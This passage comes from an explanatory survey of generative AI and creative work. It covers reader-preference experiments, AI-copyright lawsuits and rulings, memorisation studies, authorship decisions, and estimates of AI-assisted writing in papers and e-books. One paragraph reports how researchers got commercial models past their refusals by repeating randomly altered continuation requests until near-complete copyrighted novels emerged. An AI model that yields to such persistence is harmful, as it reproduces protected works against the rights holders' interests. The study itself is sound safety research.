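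Porter and Machery think that readers preferred GPT-3.5's poems because they were easier to understand, and then took their own enjoyment as a sign of human authorship. About 90% of the people in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. GPT-3.5's poems also rhymed on every line 89% of the time, compared with 40% for the human poems, which may have matched what occasional readers expect of a poem. Davis (2024) replied in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. He could be right about the poems without contradicting the experiments, which measured what inexperienced readers like. The ratings rest on only five GPT-3.5 poems and five human ones, and the model is now obsolete.

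*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI writing with the work of writers who had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing. These writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Then 28 MFA-trained experts and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. The experts included the people who had written the human passages, but nobody judged their own.

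At first the models only had instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. They report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If p is the share of pairs in which readers chose the AI passage, the ratio here is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one:

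odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of about 8 therefore means that readers chose the AI in 74% of pairs, not eight times as often. The table gives the results as approximate percentages.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
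| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, quality of writing | 58% | 70% |

The experts clearly preferred the human writers' work to that of the prompted models, while general readers slightly preferred the models' writing. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI writing, partly because fine-tuning removed habits, such as overusing clichés, that had put the experts off. Pangram, an AI-text detector, caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, so their percentages are averages of very different tastes.

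This is strong evidence that by 2025 a fine-tuned model could imitate an author over a page or so better than a trained writer could, which also matters for the copyright disputes. But the human writers were imitating someone else's style, and nobody compared the model's output with the writers' own best work. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81 per author. Turning that raw text into a coherent novel would still take considerable human work.

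### Telling generated pictures from human ones

In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, a 2024 study of artworks, participants could not reliably tell generated pictures from human ones. Those who scored high on empathy seemed somewhat more sensitive to the difference, but they still did no better than chance. Participants also liked the generated pictures more, though this result depends on which human works the researchers chose.

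Much of the evidence on photographs concerns faces. According to earlier research summarized in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, people find it nearly impossible to tell generated faces from photographs of real ones. A portrait is a relatively easy test for a generator because it has one subject and often a plain background. A street demonstration has many more details that could reveal that an image was generated, so the results for faces don't necessarily apply to news pictures.

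People are also poor judges of their own ability to spot generated work. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, a 2024 paper that reviews such tests, notes that people could often detect the output of early models but frequently do no better than chance with newer ones. This holds for faces, videos, artworks, poetry and other texts, even when people say they are very sure.

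## From January 2023: the legal dispute over training data and authorship

On January 13, 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in a federal court in San Francisco. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on pictures from the web without asking the people who made them, including the three plaintiffs.

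Courts have since had to treat three questions separately: whether a developer may copy protected works to train a model, whether a particular picture or text from the model infringes someone's copyright, and who, if anyone, owns what the model produces. A lawfully trained model could still produce an infringing picture of Darth Vader, and a picture that doesn't infringe any copyright may still have no owner.

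### Fair use and its four factors

To train a model, a developer first downloads the works, which means copying them. In the United States, copying without permission is lawful if it counts as fair use. Courts weigh four factors, which Grant (2026) explains in *Midjourney strikes back*: how and why the copier used the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it the copier took, and whether the copying hurts the original's market.

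The second factor usually favours artists and novelists, since creative works get stronger protection than factual ones. The third looks bad for developers, who copy whole works, but it isn't decisive. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of entire books because its search tool showed readers only snippets.

Most of the argument is therefore about the first and fourth factors. A use is "transformative" if it has a new purpose or character, as a parody does. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Andy Warhol's foundation, which had licensed his portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and licensing it to illustrate an article about Prince served much the same purpose as the photograph.

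The fourth factor can include lost licence fees as well as lost sales. But an owner can always say the copier should have paid a fee, so courts usually count only fees in markets that exist or are likely to develop. In 1994 the New York appeals court counted them against the oil company Texaco, which had photocopied journal articles for its scientists, because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to photocopy.

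### The first American rulings

The first ruling on AI training concerned a search engine for legal research, not a generator. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built the search engine and trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for the database Westlaw. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, according to the ABA Journal. On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had the same purpose as Westlaw and had marketed its product as a cheaper replacement. It also said Ross had obtained the headnotes through another company after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's summary of the case.

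The Third Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Its opinion binds trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York and California, where the main suits against generator makers are pending. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes it as the first appellate dispute over AI training and fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected others to cite its reasoning in such cases almost at once. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting the headnotes at all. The group, which represents authors who favour wide access to their work, invokes the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a sentence if there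 are only a few ways to state its idea.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on language models trained on books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called the training of Anthropic's model Claude "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use.

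In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, but only because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence of market harm. He thought training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. A model can produce endless novels, biographies and articles that compete with the works it learned from without copying them, a harm he called market dilution. Alsup had compared the authors' complaint in his own case to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can turn out countless competing works.

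Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Many of the seven million files were duplicates or books whose owners had not registered them in time to qualify. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For this many books, damages could have totalled between $360 million and $72 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle even after winning on training. Because the $3,000 per book settled piracy claims, it is a poor guide to what a training licence would cost.

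### The OpenAI cases

The next major American ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases were combined in Stein's court. In September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment, a decision without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

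Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for damages and Stein found that OpenAI had infringed every one, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion. The news publishers also object to chatbots looking up current articles and using them in answers. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their brief, in which they argue that this isn't fair use either, and that publishing an article openly online does not give permission. A court could allow training but forbid this practice, since an answer that summarises this morning's news competes quite directly with the newspaper.

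On November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The actors' and screenwriters' unions support the plaintiffs, as do the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the film-maker Ken Burns. OpenAI and Microsoft have support from outside the technology industry, including from the American Library Association, Authors Alliance and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Midjourney, which faces lawsuits of its own, also supports them. The US Justice Department backed the companies too, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

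The developers' best argument is that copyright protects a writer's particular expression but not facts, ideas or style. A novelist may study a hundred thrillers and write another without owing their authors anything, and developers say a model also extracts general patterns. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) formally supports neither side but regards training as highly transformative. He argues that copyright owners can't claim a market in transformative uses, and that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The second claim is plausible for web pictures, since spending one minute finding the owner of each of the five billion pictures in Stable Diffusion's source collection would take about 9,500 years.

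Artists and authors reply that a person who reads a hundred thrillers doesn't then produce a million more. Developers pay for processors, electricity and engineers, and creative work is the only input they expect to get free, although the models would be worthless without it. Developers wouldn't have to find five billion owners, because they could license large collections from agencies and publishers and do without the rest, though the models would be somewhat worse. In Stein's case, the Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and directors, filed a brief arguing that training licences are workable, though it formally took no side.

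The two sides differ most on market dilution. In fair use cases, courts traditionally consider whether the copying harms the market for the work that was copied, and a reader who enjoys a generated romance hasn't received a copy of any particular novel. Sag calls the dilution theory speculative and thinks one author's right in one book is a poor fit for a harm to authors collectively. But he accepts that a less direct kind of substitution could count in some cases. The plaintiffs can point to the volume of generated work. In November 2025 the music service Deezer was receiving over 50,000 fully generated tracks a day, and by July 2026 nearly 90,000, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). However, many of these tracks may have had no listeners.

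In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers preferred passages from a fine-tuned ChatGPT to those of trained writers. This is better evidence of substitution than the authors suing Meta had offered. It is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on one author's complete works. It is much harder to show what any one author lost to a general model trained on millions of books.

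The judges also disagree about how to treat pirated copies. Alsup treated the pirate library as a separate use that needed its own fair use analysis, while Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they served. Sag wants courts to weigh unlawful sources under the fourth factor, as one consideration among several. The choice could be worth billions of dollars, because Anthropic won on training and still had to pay over the pirated copies.

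### Artists and studios against the image generators

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' original complaint in October 2023 but allowed an amended version, with Runway as a fourth defendant, to go ahead in August 2024. The artists argue, in part, that Stable Diffusion itself is an infringing copy because it contains their pictures in compressed form. On September 28, 2026, Orrick postponed the hearing on summary judgment and on whether the artists can sue on behalf of others. He will now hold it on September 29, 2027, more than four and a half years after the suit began, and he doesn't expect to allow further delays, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

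Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. They object both to Midjourney's training and to its pictures of characters such as Yoda, Bart Simpson and Bugs Bunny. Midjourney has never published its training data, but on September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved terms, agreed by both sides, for disclosing it to the studios. Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 and its video model, with their captions, into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must swear that nothing is missing (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The studios should then be able to count how many of their pictures are in the collection.

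Midjourney in turn wants to know how the studios use AI. It argues that if they train models on other people's work, that is strong evidence that the industry considers the practice fair. The studios' lawyer called this a fishing expedition. In June, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or protected, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Midjourney asked for a review. Industry practice may carry some weight, but a studio's own infringement wouldn't make Midjourney's copying lawful.

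Midjourney has also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it is liable for what its users do. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited the liability of internet providers whose customers pirate music. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. The comparison with an internet provider seems weak, because Midjourney generates the images itself, while a provider only carries other people's files.

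Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in London. By the end of the trial in June 2025, it had abandoned its main claim because it had no evidence that anyone had trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about infringing outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its one remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion was an illegal import because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith, 2025). She held that an "infringing copy" must at some point have contained a copy, and the model's weights never did, as the barrister Adde (2026) explains.

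Getty won on a minor point. Some generated pictures carried imitations of its subsidiary iStock's watermark and, in one instance, Getty's own, according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025). Getty took the import claim to the Court of Appeal in autumn 2026. A win there would not establish whether training in Britain is lawful, because the training claim is no longer part of the case.

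| Case | Began | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | 2020 | Thomson Reuters won on appeal |
| Andersen v. Stability AI | January 2023 | Hearing on September 29, 2027 |
| Getty v. Stability AI (London) | January 2023 | Getty mostly lost, then appealed |
| Kadrey v. Meta | July 2023 | Meta won on training |
| OpenAI cases | From 2023 | Motions for summary judgment before Judge Stein |
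| Bartz v. Anthropic | August 2024 | Settlement of $1.5 billion |
| Disney and others v. Midjourney | June 2025 | Studios examining the training data |

### Licences and opt-outs

Some developers were paying for training data before anyone sued. OpenAI licensed pictures from the agency Shutterstock in 2021 and later called them critical to training DALL-E. Courts disagree about whether such deals prove that a market exists. Sag argues that a licence bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not. In June 2026 Getty also made a deal with OpenAI. Gould (2026) describes it as a display agreement in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* and asks what it will mean for the fair treatment of artists.

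How much say creators have over the use of their work for training depends largely on who holds the rights. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training licence and let them refuse. A photographer who has signed broad rights over to an agency may not have that choice. An illustrator who posts her work on her own website has nobody to negotiate for her.

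The European Union relies more on opt-outs. Since 2019 its law has allowed companies to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the rights in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable notice. Developers favour this arrangement because it treats owners who don't object as having given permission. But a notice on an illustrator's website does not cover copies that other people have posted, and it can't remove a picture from an existing model.

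Voluntary schemes have similar problems. By March 2023, people had used a service from the start-up Spawning to withdraw about 80 million pictures from the training of Stable Diffusion 3, mostly through large platforms acting for their members. When OpenAI announced DALL-E 3 that September, it offered artists a form that required them to submit each picture separately. An artist with thousands of drawings online would have needed weeks to submit them all.

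### Getting training pictures out of Stable Diffusion

Judge Smith's finding about the weights fits what is known about most pictures. Stable Diffusion's parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, and its developers used about 600 million pictures in the last rounds of training alone. That averages under seven bytes per picture, which is not enough to store a short caption. But a model can use more of its capacity for some pictures than for others.

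In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes and colleagues looked for pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorised. They picked the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all. If many of the pictures generated from a caption were almost identical despite different starting noise, the model had probably memorised that picture.

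A program compared the 500 results for each caption and looked for groups of at least ten that closely resembled one another. It divided every picture into 16 tiles and used the difference between the least similar tiles, because otherwise any two objects on a white background would look alike. The researchers then checked the suspicious results against the training pictures, using the distance

distance(a, b) = √[Σ (a_i − b_i)² / n]

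where a_i and b_i are corresponding colour values between 0 and 1, and n is the number of values. They counted a distance below 0.15 as a copy. If every value differed by 0.1, for example, the distance would be 0.1 and the picture would count.

They found 94 copies by this measure and 109 by eye, or about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried. They had chosen the pictures most likely to be memorised, so the rate for an ordinary picture must be far lower. But they tried only one prompt for each picture and may have missed some copies. Over half of the copies were photographs whose main subject was a recognisable person. Nearly all the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training data, which supports OpenAI's earlier decision to remove duplicates before training DALL-E 2.

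Removing duplicates isn't a complete remedy. When Carlini and colleagues tested Google's Imagen on 500 unusual pictures, it reproduced three that appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures.

### Whole books in language models

Language models can memorise far more of a popular book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured this by giving a model 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Because they had the weights, they could do this without generating any text, by multiplying together the probabilities the model gave to each correct token. For the result to reach 50%, those probabilities must average about 98.6%. This is practically impossible by lucky guessing, since ordinary sentences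 have several reasonable continuations at almost every step. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reached this level for about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the suit against Meta.

The difference fits the evidence in Kadrey's case, where experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words in a row from any of the plaintiffs' books. A famous novel appears online in many quotations and pirated copies, so its sentences recur often in a model's training data. The difference also complicates class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of thousands, because the authors' books may have been treated very differently.

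Companies that host their models can add filters, but these are imperfect. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue it. If a model refused at first, they repeated the request with small random changes until one version worked. They then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact passages. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Gemini and Grok did not need the altered requests. GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before refusing to continue. Few readers would go to this much trouble for a novel they can borrow from a library, and all four models have since been replaced by newer ones.

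### Why courts care about memorisation

If a model contains a copy of a book, anyone who distributes the model may be distributing the book. This matters especially for open weights, which can't be recalled. A Munich court accepted the argument for song lyrics in a 2025 case against OpenAI, and for music in 2026, when it ruled on a suit by the German collecting society GEMA against the song generator Suno. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an approximation instead of the original data. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of the British journalists' union, says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling.

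The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs, and Judge Smith never had to decide whether a few might be recoverable. The Munich court considered specific songs and had evidence that the model could reproduce them. Carlini and colleagues recovered 109 pictures from Stable Diffusion, which is consistent with the model holding almost none of Getty's photographs.

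Memorisation also affects fair use. Google was allowed to copy whole books because it showed the public only snippets, and a chatbot that recites chapters would lose that defence. The New York Times's complaint included long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, and OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used contrived prompts. Sag argues that courts should judge a model by its output under realistic conditions. That is a sensible test of harm to the market, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the model contains a copy, since a model may contain copies that it doesn't reproduce under those conditions.

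An output can infringe copyright without being an exact copy, because American courts ask whether it is substantially similar to protected parts of the original. Characters are protected if they are distinctive enough. In January 2024 the researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen showed in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney would produce recognisable characters from *Toy Story* when asked for "animated toys", so a user could infringe without meaning to. In October 2025 Judge Stein allowed the authors to pursue a similar claim about text, after reading a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and a plan for a sequel, both written by ChatGPT. A picture that only imitates an artist's style usually does not infringe, although this imitation is what many illustrators resent most.

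An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such advice but doesn't have to.

### Who owns a generated work

The US Copyright Office first ruled on a Midjourney user's rights in a case about a comic, *Zarya of the Dawn* by Kris Kashtanova. The Office registered the comic in September 2022, then learned from social media that Midjourney had made the pictures. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The Office reasoned that prompting Midjourney is like commissioning an artist, who decides how the picture looks even if the client has firm wishes.

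Jason Allen had worked much harder on a single picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022. Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions, then edited the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with another program. The Copyright Office was willing to consider protecting his own edits, but he refused to give up his claim to what Midjourney had produced, so in September 2023 it rejected the whole application. Allen sued a year later.

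Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, took a more extreme position, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author of a picture and claiming the copyright as the program's owner. In March 2025 an appeals court in Washington ruled that an author must be human. The law ties the length of copyright to the author's lifetime and lets the author's widow or widower inherit rights, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). *Thaler v. Perlmutter* does not settle Allen's case, because Thaler's application claimed no human contribution.

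In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, however long, do not currently give a user enough control to be the author, because the same prompt can produce many different pictures. It said that revising prompts until a good picture appears is closer to rolling dice again than to drawing. But people can own what they add, such as their own drawing if it remains visible in the result, later edits, or a creative arrangement of generated parts. The next day, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture that Kent Keirsey had assembled by repeatedly selecting regions and having a generator redraw them.

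The strongest objection is the comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had formed the image, because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. Photographers also take hundreds of pictures and keep one, and nature supplies much of what a landscape photograph shows. The Office replies that photographers have more control, since a photographer who moves a lamp knows what will change. That distinction is reasonable for a user of Midjourney in 2022, but it weakens as generators follow instructions more exactly and let users edit a single part of an image.

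The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in November 2023. A man named Li used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger removed his watermark and published it without permission. The court held that Li was the author, because he had chosen more than 150 prompt terms, set the program's parameters and adjusted them until he was satisfied. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. Li may have had more control than Allen did, because Stable Diffusion lets a user fix the starting noise, so that changing one word has a repeatable effect. But in 2025 a court in Jiangsu province rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, partly because she couldn't show how she had developed them.

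In May 2025, the Copyright Office published a further report, in draft, on training. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and it took market dilution seriously. The day after publication, the White House dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who challenged the dismissal in court.

In 2022 OpenAI gave DALL-E 2 users the right to sell the pictures they generated, but a company's terms can't create a copyright that American law doesn't recognise. Kashtanova can stop someone from reprinting *Zarya of the Dawn*, but probably not from putting one of its unedited Midjourney pictures on a T-shirt.

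## From 2023: changes in published work and paid creative jobs

The authors who sued Meta had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Researchers have since measured that market, and others have studied stock pictures, commissioned art and freelance writing. These studies use real sales and earnings, which the short experiments with ChatGPT could not provide. But nobody assigned the sellers and buyers to groups at random, so the findings depend heavily on what comparison the researchers chose.

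### Counting the word "delves"

Detectors make too many mistakes to show whether ChatGPT helped with a particular text. The share of AI-assisted texts in a large collection is easier to estimate, because language models overuse certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted the words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They used each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to predict its use in 2024, then compared the prediction with its actual use. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential", a much more common word, appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model.

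Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, such as new diseases. Use of "Zika" rose sharply in 2017, and a set of pandemic words followed from 2020. Those were mostly nouns that named a subject. Of the 379 style words that surged in 2024, 66% were verbs and 14% were adjectives, and no new disease explains the increased use of words like "showcasing".

Kobak and colleagues then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. The share of abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected for a group of 291 rare words, and 13.4 points higher for a separate group of ten common words. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

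The true share must be higher, because some AI-assisted abstracts contain none of these words and others would have contained one anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for this. Let β be the share of AI-assisted texts, p the share of human texts that contain a marker word, m the share of AI-assisted texts that contain one, and q the share that researchers actually observe. Then

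q = (1 − β) · p + β · m

and so β = (q − p) / (m − p). The trend from earlier years gives p, but nobody knows m. Since it can't be more than 1,

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. Dividing this 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word implies that at least 25% were AI-assisted. With a large enough group of words, almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one, so the minimum becomes a reasonable estimate of the actual share.

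By this method, 31% of abstracts of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance in 2024, and 68% did in December 2025. By then, 89% of full papers showed signs of it somewhere, including papers in which a model polished a single paragraph. Among random 255-word passages, 68% of those from discussion sections showed signs of AI assistance, compared with 32% of those from methods sections.

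The 89% estimate also depends on whether a trend line from 2018 to 2022 still held three years later. A small error in that trend matters when most human papers also contain a marker word. With invented numbers, the formula gives 89% if q is 0.98 and p is 0.82, but 80% if p is really 0.90. People may also have picked up some of the marker words from ChatGPT, or may avoid the notorious ones. Still, a very high figure is believable, because over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models for help with writing.

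For all of 2025, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Kobak and colleagues pointed out that some of this gap may come from native speakers being better at noticing and deleting a model's odd word choices. But scientists who aren't native speakers also have more to gain from a model that can edit their English at almost no cost.

### Complaints, press releases and job adverts

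Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used a different method. They compared typical word frequencies in human and AI-written texts, then found the mixture of the two that best matched each new collection. The collections were 687,241 complaints to the American consumer finance regulator, 537,413 company press releases, 304 million job adverts and 15,919 United Nations press releases.

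| Kind of text | Estimated AI-assisted share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 17.7% | August 2024 |
| Company press releases, Newswire | 23.8% | September 2024 |
| Company press releases, PRNewswire | about 16% | September 2024 |
| LinkedIn job adverts, small firms | 5–10% | October 2023 |
| United Nations press releases | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 |

On texts from before ChatGPT, the method's false alarm rate was about 1% to 3%. The results depend on how researchers generate the AI-written texts used for comparison. Two teams that used this general approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%.

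Young, small companies were the heaviest users of AI in job adverts. AI use reached 10% to 15% in some kinds of job at firms founded after 2015, but mostly stayed below 5% at those founded before 1980. Complaints from areas with fewer university graduates showed slightly more AI use than those from better-educated areas (19.9% against 17.4%). This is unusual for a new technology, and it may mean that people who find formal letters difficult now have help writing them. Liang and colleagues did not examine whether these people's complaints succeeded more often.

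In all these collections, growth slowed sharply after late 2023, either because most of the willing users had already started or because text from newer models had become harder to detect. In biomedical papers, however, the estimated share kept rising throughout 2025.

### More papers from the same scientists

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million papers that scientists posted from January 2018 to June 2024 as preprints, meaning before peer review. They counted a scientist as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract showed clear signs of AI use, and compared the change in AI users' output with the change for similar scientists who had not started using it. AI users' output rose by 36% more in an archive for mathematics, physics and computing, by 53% more in a biology archive and by 60% more in a social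 science archive.

The researchers used names and institutions to guess who was a native English speaker. Scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, 43% in the mathematics and physics archive and about 89% in the other two. Those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries had increases of between 24% and 46%.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of AI. A scientist who posts ten papers has more chances to trigger the detection method than one who posts two, and someone with several papers to finish has more reason to try ChatGPT. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that AI caused the increase. Their data also end in mid-2024, before most of the rise in AI use that Holzwarth and colleagues found.

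More papers do not necessarily mean more good science. Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints from 2023 onwards a journal or conference had published. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

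Polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful work because it took time and skill. If editors can no longer rely on it, they may give more weight to an author's reputation or university. That would hurt many of the people AI has helped to write in English.

AI users also began to cite slightly newer and less famous work, and were 12% more likely to cite books. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots would send everyone to the same well-known papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, a November 2026 study whose title gives its overall conclusion, examines the vocabulary, range of topics and structure of about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025.

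### A closed magazine and a flood of books

In February 2023 Neil Clarke, the editor of the American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, stopped accepting new stories. He had received about 500 machine-written submissions that month, along with 700 ordinary ones. Clarke said that many came from people outside the field who had seen online advice about making easy money. The stories were bad, but someone still had to open and reject each one. He reopened submissions in March and kept his ban on AI-written work. He could have kept these submissions out by accepting stories only from writers he knew, but he worried that this would create barriers for new and foreign authors.

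No editor screens the books on Amazon's self-publishing service. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel sampled 333,000 of the roughly ten million e-books released there between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases were about 100,000 from 2020 to 2022 and had passed 300,000 by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel measured how widely each book was read by the number of readers who had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale.

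The average new book attracted fewer readers than before. But publishing more books can produce more successful ones even when the average falls. If a category goes from 1,000 new books a month to 3,000, the typical book may be worse while the 200th-best is better. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the top 100 books in each category and month were no more popular than before, but the next thousand were more popular.

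They then estimated the benefit to readers, or consumer surplus, which is the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. In the simplest version of their model, it is proportional to

log(1 + Σ e^(δ_j))

where δ_j measures the appeal of book j. A book with an appeal of 2 adds 7.4 to the sum, while one with an appeal of −2 adds 0.14. It therefore takes about 55 of the weaker books to add as much as one of the better ones.

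The estimate has shrunk as the economists revised the paper. In January 2026 they suggested that AI could eventually raise readers' benefit by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from May, put the gain at roughly 10% if releases tripled permanently. The current version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain from AI books as modest. Even that may be too high, because the sum above can only rise when someone adds a book and leaves out the time readers spend looking past books they don't want.

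According to the current version, more than half of the books released in 2025 contain AI text, and these books have fewer readers than books without it. Most of the difference in readership comes from which authors use AI. Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT came out have since released more books than they used to, including about as many without AI text as before.

### What happened to novelists' sales

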